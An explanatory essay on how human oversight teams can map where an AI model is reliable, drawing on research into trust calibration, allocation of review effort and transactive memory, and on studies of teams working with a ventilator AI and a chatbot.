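# How human oversight teams can keep an accurate picture of what an AI model does well and badly

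## What is a map of model competence, and why does an oversight team need one?

A map of model competence is a person's or team's set of beliefs about where an AI model gets things right and wrong. For example, lawyers who use a model to summarise contracts may believe that it handles English leases well and German ones badly, and so read the German summaries more carefully. Such beliefs can be detailed or vague, and they can be false. They matter most to overseers, the people responsible for accepting, checking, correcting or stopping a model's work. An oversight team consists of two or more overseers who share that responsibility, together with the model or models they oversee.

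An overseer can accept a model's output, check it, or discard it and redo the work. Accepting it takes no time up front but lets errors through. Checking takes time and catches most errors, but rarely all. Redoing the work usually takes the longest and wastes anything useful in the output. If checking took no time or effort, overseers would check everything, and their beliefs about the model would hardly matter.

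*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that AI assistants often produce more answers than people can review before the answers reach users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where running more coding agents gives a company more code to review but no more time for reviewers to judge it. Overseers therefore have to choose what to check before they know whether it is wrong, and they base that choice on what they believe about the model.

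### The error boundary and what people believe about it

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest formal version. A model h receives an input x and recommends an action h(x). Its error boundary is a function f that assigns "true" to every input where the recommendation is correct and "false" to every other input. A second function, m: x′ → {T, F}, marks the inputs on which the person working with the model trusts it. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) likens the error boundary itself to a map, but because the boundary is a fact about the model, it helps to reserve "map" for what a person believes about it.

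The prime on x′ is there because people and models often have different information. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor uses a classifier's advice to decide whether to enrol a patient in a costly programme after discharge from hospital. The doctor may know that the patient skips medication, which the records omit, while the classifier may have recent test results that the doctor has not seen. The doctor has to describe the classifier's failures using what the doctor can observe, but the failures may depend on other information. Where m and f differ, the doctor either follows bad advice or overrides good advice.

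Knowing where a model fails can be worth more than knowing its overall accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin that was initially right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which produced the right answer but earned nothing. A worker who knew only Marvin's accuracy could expect to earn nothing, because always accepting its advice gave an expected 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as always computing. A worker who knew which objects Marvin got wrong could compute those and accept its advice on the rest, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object. The researchers also randomised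 the true labels, so workers could learn where Marvin failed but could not get better at the task itself.

### Regions and degrees of reliability

In practice, overseers seldom judge each input separately. They sort the work into regions, which are classes of tasks or inputs that they can recognise and treat alike, such as "contracts in German". Recognition is the hardest requirement to meet. For example, the class "inputs unlike the training data" may predict errors very well, but overseers cannot use it if they cannot tell which inputs belong to it.

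A model's reliability in a region is the share of its outputs there that are correct by a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because a small change in the question can change the measured reliability. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on the kind of document work that regulated financial firms do every day. One task was to decide whether a closing balance agreed with a list of transactions and, if not, to give the discrepancy. One model performed at about chance when deciding whether the figures agreed, and far worse when giving the amount. A single map entry for "reconciliation" that combined the two questions would hide this difference.

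Reliability comes in degrees, so the map should as well. For each region r, let p_r be the true reliability, b_r the reliability that the overseer believes in, and w_r the region's share of the work. A simple measure of how wrong the map is adds up the gaps, weighted by how much work falls in each region:

map error = Σ w_r |b_r − p_r|

Suppose, for illustration, that a model handles 1,000 items of three types.

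| Type | Items | Error rate | Errors | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1% | 6 | 0.99 |
| B | 200 | 30% | 60 | 0.70 |
| C | 200 | 2% | 4 | 0.98 |
| All | 1,000 | 7% | 70 | 0.93 |

An overseer who believes "93% everywhere" is exactly right about the average, but the map error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.092, which means the belief is off by about nine percentage points on average. The belief also gives the overseer no reason to look at one item before another.

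The numbers are invented, but real models show a similar pattern. Ahuja's models made no errors when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, but averaged 79.9% on reconciliation. One of them was right on 92.7% of elements across all the tasks, but on only 31.9% in reconciliation. A team that had only the overall figure would have expected about 93% accuracy on reconciliation, where the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

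### Trust, reliance, calibration and resolution

Describing all this as a question of how far people trust the model is too loose, because trusting a model is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that gives the standard account of this difference, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which for an overseer means acting on the model's output. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to set it up, or distrust it but be too busy to do without it.

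Later evidence supports separating trust from dependence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between people's answers on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow an AI's advice, but the questionnaire still accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with the advice.

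Surveys provide cruder evidence of the same thing. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 46% of people worldwide were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% reported relying on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The two figures come from different questions, and the second covers only work, so the difference between them is not meaningful. But a manager who asked a team how much it trusted the model would learn little about how much unchecked work was going out. A count of accepted outputs would not show whether the team was accepting the right ones, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice, and the same person can do both.

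Lee and See also distinguish several ways trust can fail to fit a machine. Trust calibration is the match between how reliable people believe a system is and how reliable it is. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Resolution is how much a person's trust varies when the system's true capability varies, and it is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and whether it follows changes over time. A map of model competence can go out of date overnight if the developer changes the model.

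The overseer who believes "93% everywhere" is well calibrated overall but has no resolution, because the estimate is the same for every type while true reliability ranges from 70% to 99%. A colleague who puts type A at 90%, type B at 60% and type C at 89% underrates the model on every type and would put its overall reliability at about 84%. The colleague's map error is also 0.092, but the colleague knows that the model is least reliable on type B and can look for errors there.

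Map error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a map is useful. The order of the regions matters most for deciding what to check first, while their estimated reliability matters more for deciding whether to use the model at all. At the stakes in Bansal and colleagues' game, accepting unchecked advice is worthwhile only when the model's reliability is above 80%. An overseer who wrongly estimated its reliability on type A at 75% would do 600 items by hand to avoid six errors.

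### What the map is worth when checks are scarce

Suppose the team has time to check 200 of the 1,000 items and catches 90% of the errors in the items it checks. If it picks items at random, it will see about 14 of the model's 70 errors and catch between 12 and 13, leaving about 57. If the same team spends the same hours checking all of type B instead, it will see 60 errors and catch 54. That leaves 16 errors, with six in type B, six in type A and four in type C.

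A wrong map can be worse than no map. If a team wrongly believed that type C was the weak spot, it would use all 200 of its checks there, catch three or four errors and miss about 66.

The example favors the map in two ways. It assumes that overseers catch errors equally well everywhere, but work that is hard for the model may be hard for people too. If overseers caught only half the errors in type B, checking all of it would leave 40 errors, against about 62 for random checking, so the map would still help, but by less. More important, the errors in the example are heavily concentrated. If the model had been wrong 7% of the time in every region, any 200 checks would have done equally well.

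*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) combined AI predictions with human answers to estimate the results of a 68-question survey. The uncertainty remaining after the AI's predictions differed about tenfold between questions, but directing more human effort to the harder questions reduced the number of human answers needed for the same accuracy by at most 4.5%, compared with an even spread. This is partly because, when estimating averages, the best amount of effort grows with the square root of the difficulty, so a tenfold difference in difficulty justifies only about three times the effort. Concentrating effort helps more when the goal is to catch errors, since each check in type B finds thirty times as many errors as a check in type A. Still, the survey suggests that uneven reliability won't always lead to savings as large as those in the example.

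An overseer also needs information that a map of reliability leaves out, such as how much harm an error would do. Park and colleagues score the value of reviewing an answer as the chance that it is wrong, times how readily a reviewer could correct it, times the harm it would do, divided by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 20%. Whether they ranked answers by risk of error alone or by the full score, about 60% of the wrong answers went unreviewed, close to the lowest share possible. But 88% of the wrong answers stayed uncorrected when ranked by risk alone, compared with 72% when ranked by the full score. The researchers planted the errors and applied corrections by rule, so the figures do not measure what human reviewers would achieve, but the reasoning still applies to the example. If one error in type C did as much harm as twenty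 in type B, the 200 checks would belong in type C.

### Where a map comes from

Overseers have three sources for their beliefs about a model. One is direct experience: they check outputs, or live with the consequences of not checking, and notice where things go wrong. Each check serves two purposes, as in Ye and colleagues' method, where every human answer both improves an estimate and shows how hard the question is. But each team member sees only part of the model's work, and different members see different parts. If one overseer in the example handles types A and C, that person will see ten errors in 800 items and may conclude that the model hardly needs watching. A colleague who handles type B will see 60 errors in 200 items. Each has learned something true about the model, but neither has a full map of its competence until they compare notes.

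Credentials are evidence of competence that comes from someone other than the overseer, such as a test score, a certificate or an approval. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. A credential gives the overseer a starting point, but a single score can hide uneven competence, just as "93% everywhere" can.

The remaining source is the model's own reports, such as a stated confidence or a citation. Ahuja estimated how much output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1%. The estimate was 100% when the tools gave no confidence and 49% when they cited sources and stated their confidence. In the second case, the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 test configurations. The 100% figure is partly a result of the method, which let reviewers sort outputs only by stated confidence.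 A team that knew from experience that the models extracted fixed fields well would have had another reason to check those fields less. The reports were also less informative for some tasks. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence barely separated correct from incorrect statements, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

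## How do human teams learn who knows what?

Any team that divides its work has to learn whose judgment to trust on which subject, and so do overseers who compare notes about a model. A colleague who reads German badly, for example, can't reliably say whether the model's German summaries are fine. Psychologists have studied how teams learn this since 1985, when Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed the idea of transactive memory.

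Wegner's work on this question began with couples. As Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) observe in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, a person who doesn't know where the candles are can still find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does. Each partner serves as an external memory for the other, so each needs only a rough record of what the other knows in detail. Wegner called this record a directory, by analogy with computers that keep short lists of what is in each other's memories. A transactive memory system consists of a group's divided store of knowledge, its members' beliefs about who knows what, and the exchanges that use and update both.

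### One question's path through a team

Imagine a team of three property lawyers, Weber, Novak and Shah. A client asks Shah whether a tenant can end a German lease early, and Shah doesn't know.

The team began to prepare for this question months earlier, when Shah received news of a German court ruling and forwarded it to Weber, who handles German leases. This is group-level encoding, in which someone notices an item of knowledge and the group settles who will hold it. During storage, Weber keeps the content of the ruling, while Shah remembers only that Weber handles such matters. Retrieval starts when the client's question arrives. Shah finds Weber's name under German leases in a mental directory, asks Weber, and passes the answer on. If Shah's directory had no entry for German leases, Shah could ask Novak whom to ask.

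Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, says a group must do three things well for this to work. Its members must learn who knows what (directory updating), pass new information to the right person (information allocation), and use what they know about one another to plan their searches (retrieval coordination).

The exchange also changes what each member knows. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Argote and Ren, 2012) describes how members who perform tasks and answer questions on a subject gain credibility, which is their colleagues' willingness to rely on what they know. Colleagues then send them more of the new information on that subject, which increases specialization, the degree to which each member knows things the others do not. So when colleagues believe that Weber knows about German leases, they send Weber more information about them, which helps make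 that belief true.

The same loop can entrench a mistake. If Weber's answer was wrong and nobody found out, Shah would still trust Weber more and go back to Weber for the next ruling. An answer that nobody has faulted builds credibility almost as well as one that somebody has checked, although it is much weaker evidence.

### Where the entries come from

New teams have no history of questions and answers to draw on. According to Wegner and colleagues, people start by guessing what a stranger knows from the stranger's sex, age and other social categories, then refine those guesses. One person may agree to take charge of a subject, as when one partner pays the bills and becomes the couple's source on money. People also pick up signs of expertise from conversation. For example, someone who likes the zoo seems likely to know about animals. They also notice who heard a piece of news first, spent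 longest on it, or heard it most recently. These clues are all reasonable, but a person can use them without checking whether the supposed expert is right.

The three researchers tested part of this theory on 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. Each person worked either with their partner or with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. The pairs studied 64 sentences from seven fields, such as food, history and television, and tried to remember an underlined item in each. They could not talk while they studied. For some pairs, the experimenters assigned each field to one person as its expert. After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down alone what they remembered. The table gives the average number of items that at least one member of the pair recalled.

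| | No fields assigned | Fields assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

When no fields were assigned, couples remembered more than strangers, though the researchers call this result "not particularly robust". When the experimenters assigned the fields, strangers remembered more, as the researchers had predicted, and the difference was larger. A couple already has an unspoken division, and partners who sometimes follow the new plan and sometimes the old one will leave gaps. A manager who gives an established team a new chart of responsibilities may cause the same confusion, at least for a while. However, the experiment covers only how pairs divided the learning, because partners could not ask each other anything.

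The researchers also asked people who was more expert in each of the seven fields. Partners agreed on 5.5 fields on average. Strangers, who judged themselves against a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.0, slightly but significantly above the 3.5 expected by chance. They had little basis for judging except ideas about what men and women know. The review *Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) describes another experiment, in which Hollingshead and Fraidin found that people used gender stereotypes to infer what their partners knew, and that these inferences affected who took responsibility for which subject. A stereotype that was false of a pair at first could then become true, because the person who gets the cooking questions will learn about cooking.

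Wegner and colleagues asked people to choose whether they or their partner had more expertise, which produced only a ranking. A ranking is enough to decide who should memorise the history items, but the person who knows most in a team may still know too little for others to accept their work unchecked.

### More than a shared understanding

Researchers often define a transactive memory system as "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon consider this definition incomplete for three reasons. One is that it leaves out how knowledge is divided among people. If Weber, Novak and Shah had all taken the same course in German tenancy law, and each knew the others had taken it, they would understand who knew what but gain nothing from asking one another.

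It also leaves out what members do. Lewis and Herndon distinguish a system's structure from its processes. The structure is the organised store of knowledge, including who knows what and the members' shared view of it. The processes are the exchanges through which members take in, store and retrieve that knowledge. A correct staff directory would capture part of the structure, but the team would still fail if Shah never forwarded the court rulings to Weber. When Lewis and other researchers studied groups that had one member replaced, errors in the processes explained poor performance better than gaps in the structure did.

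Finally, the short definition describes something fixed, but structure and processes keep changing each other. Members use the directory to decide who should get a question or a piece of news, and each exchange refines the directory. Over time, they agree more about who knows what, while their own knowledge overlaps less. They may also combine what they know to produce knowledge that no member had before.

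The theory assumes that members want to share what they know, but they don't always. In a study of security professionals cited by Lewis and Herndon, Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak argued that experts with conflicting goals may keep useful knowledge to themselves.

Lewis and Herndon also argue that how well members learn about one another depends on the kind of work. They expect transactive memory to develop more, and to help more, when a task divides into parts that need different skills, when members share a goal, and when people can demonstrate that an answer is correct, which makes it obvious who knows the subject. Where there is no agreed right answer, a range of experts may only produce more disagreement. These are predictions they left for others to test. If they are right, teams will learn least about one another's competence in work where errors are hardest to see.

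### What training together does

In the best-known experiment on work groups, *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, participants worked in same-gender groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. Those who had trained in a group stayed in it, while those who had trained individually joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

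To find out why, the researchers videotaped the groups at work. Judges rated how much members differed in which parts of the procedure they remembered, how smoothly they worked together, and how much they trusted one another's knowledge of the radio. Liang and colleagues concluded from the ratings that group training helped mainly by fostering transactive memory. The evidence that group training helped is strong, because the experimenters decided who trained with whom. The explanation is less certain, because they inferred transactive memory from behaviour, and people who have already worked together differ from strangers in other ways too.

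Two later experiments by members of the same research group make the explanation more plausible. In one, people who had trained individually did a team-building exercise with their new group before the test, but they still did worse than groups that had trained together, so familiarity alone was not enough. In the other, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) gave people who had trained individually a ranking of each member's skills at the parts of the task. This improved both their transactive memory scores and their performance, even though they had not discussed their skills with one another. A written account of who is good at what can therefore replace some of the experience of working together, if it is accurate.

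Training in teamwork can also help, if it covers the right skills. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, found that teams trained in problem-solving, interpersonal relationships, goal setting and role allocation had more transactive memory and performed better. Role allocation may distinguish this training from ordinary team-building, because it gives people a reason to discuss who will handle what. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, reviewed 64 studies and likewise concluded that transactive memory systems form through communication about expertise.

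Members can't easily use what they learn this way on another team. Argote and Ren give the example of a market research team in which one person writes the questions, another handles sampling and analysis, and a third deals with clients. If the question writer moves to a team that expects question writers to do the sampling too, that skill is less useful there. They also cite Huckman and Pisano, who found large differences in how well the same cardiac surgeon performed the same operation at different hospitals. This finding fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because hospitals differ in many ways besides who knows whom.

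Argote and Ren are more optimistic about changes in the work itself. In a computer simulation by Ren, Carley and Argote, transactive memory helped more when problems changed and knowledge became obsolete than when problems stayed the same. A team that knows who understands a subject can take a new problem to that person. That advantage depends on the experts keeping their knowledge current, and on the team noticing if they don't.

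### Agreement and accuracy

Team members can all agree about who the expert is and still be wrong. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (Brandon and Hollingshead, 2004) therefore describes a transactive memory system by three separate qualities. Accuracy is how correct members' beliefs about one another's expertise are. Sharedness is how closely members' pictures of the system match. Validation is how much members take part in the system. The best state, which the paper calls convergence, is high on all three.

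A team can have one of these qualities without another. Suppose, for example, that Novak once practised in Berlin and knows much more about German leases than Weber does.

| What the team believes and does | Accuracy | Sharedness | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three name Novak and send German questions to Novak | High | High | High |
| All three name Weber and send German questions to Weber | Low | High | High |
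| All three name Novak, but each looks up German law alone | High | High | Low |

To its members, a team that relies on Weber feels the same as one that relies on Novak. In both cases, they agree on whom to ask, and they get an answer. More discussion among the three might not reveal the mistake unless it brought out something new, such as Novak's years in Berlin.

Brandon and Hollingshead build their account from units that each link a task, the expertise it needs and a person, such as "review the lease, German tenancy law, Weber". A team can therefore be right about what everyone knows but still misjudge what a task requires, for instance by sending a tax question to the tenancy expert because it contains the word "lease".

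Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, studied established groups at a large clothing and sporting goods company. Earlier studies had mostly looked at laboratory groups or groups formed for a single project. Austin measured how much relevant knowledge each group had, how far its members specialized, how far they agreed about who knew what, and, separately, how accurate those beliefs were. The combined score on all four measures was higher in groups that did better at meeting their goals and in groups whose work was rated highly, whether by members or by outsiders. This held both for knowledge about the task and for knowledge about relationships outside the group.

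Austin's study shows that the theory applies to people who have worked together for a long time. But a combined score can't show how much each part contributes. A group could score well because its members are knowledgeable, which would help even if nobody knew who knew what.

### How closely team knowledge and performance go together

The largest summary of this research covers both transactive memory and shared mental models, which are similar ideas among members about the task, the team and how the work should go. For example, part of a sales team's shared mental model might be the figure that everyone considers a successful month. Unlike a shared mental model, a transactive memory system also depends on members knowing different things.

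In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) combined 128 studies of 4,943 teams. They found that "team cognition", their term for both kinds of knowledge, had a correlation of 0.35 with performance after correction for imprecise measurement, and 0.30 without it. Even the corrected figure means that team cognition accounts for only about 12% of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.39 for shared or accurate mental models and 0.29 for divided (transactive) knowledge.

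The difference between these two figures is uncertain. An earlier analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), with about half as many studies, found a higher figure for divided knowledge, 0.44 against 0.32. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams now have more need of a common picture because they have become more specialized and spread out. But researchers also usually measure the two kinds of knowledge differently, and their analysis could not separate the effect of the method from that of the knowledge. Results also vary considerably between settings. For divided knowledge, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues estimate that most true correlations lie between 0.07 and 0.51. Chou, Lin and Chou, who followed 98 undergraduates over time, found no significant link between transactive memory and team performance.

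Another drawback of the 0.39 figure is that it combines studies of how closely members' ideas matched one another with studies of how closely those ideas matched an expert's. It therefore can't show whether teams do better because their members agree or because they are right.

The correlations also don't show what causes what. Knowing who knows what may improve performance, but success may also lead members to think better of one another's knowledge. Years of working together may improve both a team's directory and its results. Cohesion, or how attached members feel to the team, could also improve both. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues tested the role of cohesion and found that cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 12% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 17%. Some of the link therefore remains after accounting for cohesion, but the other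 explanations are still possible. Experiments like the one with the radios provide better evidence of cause, though for a much narrower range of teams and tasks.

### What the usual questionnaire measures

Many studies of transactive memory use a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. Members rate their team on specialization (whether they know different things), credibility (whether they rely on one another's knowledge) and coordination (whether they work together smoothly). Lewis took these three qualities from the behaviour that judges looked for in Liang and colleagues' radio groups. Researchers have since adapted the questionnaire for teams that include an AI.

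Lewis designed the scale as an indirect measure. If a team shows all three qualities at once, a working transactive memory system is the likely cause. Lewis and Herndon warn against reading the scores separately, because a team may coordinate well thanks to a strict schedule or a clear chain of command, whether or not anyone knows who knows what. They also describe the three qualities as signs of the system, not parts of it, so a coordination score doesn't measure how efficiently members retrieve knowledge from one another. Researchers who want to study the system's structure or processes need to measure them directly.

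The questionnaire has a more serious limit for studying accuracy, because it records what members believe about their team. As Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues note, it does not model how the team's knowledge is actually structured. The lawyers who wrongly rely on Weber could truthfully report that each of them has a specialty, that they trust one another's answers and that work passes smoothly between them, and they would score high on all three qualities. To find the mistake, someone would have to test what Weber and Novak each know about German leases, or compare Weber's past answers with what the German courts decided.

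## Does this still work when one member is an AI?

Suppose the three property lawyers add an AI model to their team. When the client asks about ending a German lease early, Shah can now ask the model instead of Weber and get an answer in seconds. Psychologists built the theory of transactive memory on studies of people, and it assumes that members take responsibility for a subject, know roughly what they know, remember what their colleagues know, change slowly, and fail in ways that others recognise. Each of these assumptions can be false when the member is an AI.

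### Five assumptions about colleagues

A person becomes a team's source on a subject partly by accepting the job. Colleagues send Weber the German rulings, and Weber reads them because others are counting on it, so the lawyers' belief in Weber's expertise has helped make Weber an expert. The same belief about a model doesn't have this effect, because asking a model more questions about German law doesn't normally improve its answers. In *Human-AI teaming* (2023), for example, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues note that developers currently freeze the algorithms in certified medical AI once clinics start using them.

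People also have a rough idea of what they know, so Weber can say that a tax question is outside the field. How well a model can report its own limits has to be measured, but some users doubt that it can. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), Meske, Hermanns and Brachten interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly use generative AI. One complained that the AI always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't.

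The same workers said that an AI picked up what they knew during a chat but lost it when they opened a new one. "So it's always like a restart," one said. This failure is the easiest to fix, because developers can store information about users between chats. Meske and colleagues recommend that developers give systems a lasting record of their users' expertise.

Human expertise usually changes slowly enough for colleagues to keep track of it, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Between updates, the model may also fall behind in a field that Weber keeps up with, unless it can look up new rulings.

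Lastly, colleagues can often tell when a lawyer is out of their depth, because the lawyer hesitates, asks for time or gives a vague answer. By contrast, *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) points out that false output from generative AI often looks highly plausible and internally coherent. People may also assume that a model that drafts English letters well must read German leases well.

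### From "who knows what" to "which answers are good"

In a human team, if Novak can't answer a tax question, Shah learns to ask someone else next time. But a model will answer questions about tax, German leases and almost anything else, so listing the subjects it can discuss in Shah's directory wouldn't help Shah decide what to ask it. Shah needs to know on which tasks the model's answers are good enough to use.

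A subject is often too broad a category for describing what an AI model does well. Weber can probably summarise a German lease, explain it to a client and cite the relevant law, because a person who learns one of these usually learns the others. The workers whom Meske and colleagues interviewed generally trusted AI to improve the wording of text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply facts they didn't know. One praised its language editing but said it always got something wrong on scientific facts. Both judgments could apply to the same report on the same subject. Brandon and Hollingshead's units link a task, the expertise it needs and a person. For a model, the unit should therefore link a task, the model and how often its output on that task is correct.

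A shared model can also erode the human members' existing specialization. Meske and colleagues cite work by Fügener and others, who found that AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them. If all three lawyers learn German tenancy law from the same model, they may all learn the same mistake, and then none of them will notice it.

### Credited with expertise, and checked anyway

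The interviewed workers also regarded the AI as knowledgeable and used it daily or several times a week, even though they said they had to verify what it told them. Meske and colleagues argue that transactive memory theory would instead predict that people drop a source they consider unreliable. They propose that people's directories include "trust markers", which prompt them to verify certain answers. In Shah's directory, an entry might read "German case citations: ask the model, then look up each one".

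The workers treated people differently from AI. One said of a supervisor, "if he says it like that, then it must be that way". An overseer who checks an AI's answers gathers evidence about its reliability, while an employee who never checks a supervisor's gathers almost none. People may therefore come to know the AI's reliability better than the supervisor's, even though they find the AI less credible.

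That depends on whether they really check. The interviews, which averaged 29 minutes, recorded what the 14 workers said they did, and all of them were regular users. In KPMG's much larger survey, two-thirds of people said they relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The interviews also didn't test whether the workers were right about which answers to distrust.

### Intensive-care teams and a ventilator

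Bienefeld and colleagues watched teams at work instead of asking them about it. At a Swiss teaching hospital, 45 teams of four intensive-care physicians and nurses each diagnosed and treated a mannequin simulating a patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusted breathing support based on data such as the patient's oxygen levels and muscle activity. All participants had worked with it for at least six months.

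A trained observer watched video recordings and noted each time someone sought information from the ventilator or a colleague, proposed a diagnosis, or voiced a doubt about what the team was saying or doing. Two physicians scored the treatment. The researchers then split the teams at the median score and examined which behaviours directly followed one another. The table gives z-scores, which compare how often a sequence occurred with how often it would occur by chance. Z-scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

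| What came first | What came next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | Proposing a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | Proposing a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Voicing a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Higher-performing teams didn't consult the ventilator significantly more often than the others, but they differed in what they did next. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to object when they can point to information from a machine, because they risk less embarrassment. In one of their examples, a team member disputes a diagnosis by pointing to the breathing pattern on the ventilator.

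The study can't show that consulting the AI led people to speak up, or that speaking up improved the treatment, because the researchers didn't decide which teams would consult the ventilator. They acknowledge that establishing cause would require a randomised trial. More skilled clinicians may read a ventilator better, object more readily and treat patients better, so skill could explain all three. The two scores for proposing a diagnosis, 3.01 and 1.55, are close enough that the difference between the groups could be chance, though the difference for voicing doubts is much larger. The negative scores may just reflect people asking a colleague a second question before offering an idea, since the analysis counted only the next recorded behaviour.

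The ventilator is also an easy case for the theory. It does one job, and participants had used it for almost three years on average, so it is much more like a specialist colleague than a chatbot is. The study shows that experienced teams can draw on such a system in their discussions, but it did not measure whether they knew when the ventilator was wrong.

### When the AI holds part of the picture

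Zercher and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to the lawyers' situation. Students formed 81 teams, and each team chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But the facts that every member received made the best candidate look bad. To identify the best candidate, members had to combine the shared facts with facts that only one member had. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human teams often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

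Some teams worked with a chatbot named Alex, based on GPT-3.5. The researchers varied how much of the information Alex had, without telling the teams.

| Team | Facts the chatbot held | Its recommendation | Teams that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | No chatbot | None | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and the chatbot | All | Right | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two people and the chatbot | One member's share | Wrong | 8 of 28 (29%) |

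A fully informed chatbot helped teams a great deal, but teams with a partly informed one did no better than people working alone. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The teams with the partly informed chatbot questioned its answers more than the teams with the fully informed one, trusted it slightly less, and followed its recommendation 41% of the time, against 79%. They were right to doubt the recommendation, but the chatbot also held true facts that nobody else on the team had and that they needed to find the best candidate. The teams discussed these facts at length and still mostly chose wrongly. In all eight teams that chose correctly, at least one person had preferred the best candidate before the discussion began.

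The chatbot was therefore a good source of the information it had been given about the candidates but a bad source of recommendations, so no single level of trust suited both. Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams distrusted the chatbot's unique facts because no human member could confirm them. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it. The two kinds of chatbot differed in whether people could confirm their facts, but also in how much information they held, whether their recommendation was right and how many people they worked with.

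The result also fits poorly with the idea of an AI as one more specialist. A member of a transactive memory system should hold unique knowledge, but the chatbot that did so didn't help. The chatbot that helped had no specialty, since every fact it held was also known to someone on the team. It helped by putting everything in one place.

Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, but they would probably choose wrongly too if given the same instructions and the same partial facts. The researchers had adjusted those instructions until the chatbot recommended a specific candidate. A simpler remedy would be to tell the team what information the AI has, though the experiment didn't test this.

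### Adapting the questionnaire

Researchers have also begun to rewrite Lewis's questionnaire for people who work with generative AI. Akgun and Toker introduced one such version in *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership* (2026). It covered specialization, coordination and credibility, along with people's ratings of their own thinking and memory and how much they offload to AI. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), they report on 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye who filled it in.

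Among the 891 students, items on two of the original three qualities, specialization and coordination, merged into a single factor, meaning that students who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. This makes some sense for one person and a chatbot. The person both decides what to hand over and manages the exchange, so there may be little difference between dividing the work and coordinating it.

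Credibility also means something different when the partner is an AI. Akgun and Toker treat it as a precondition for actively evaluating an AI's output, and *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) describes it as the process that governs both when students rely on AI and when they check it. A high credibility score could therefore mean that someone checks the AI less, or that they take it seriously enough to check it. In the students' answers, credibility had almost no correlation (0.027) with whether they had ever critically evaluated the AI's output during an academic task. The combined factor for specialization and coordination had a higher correlation (0.173), but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

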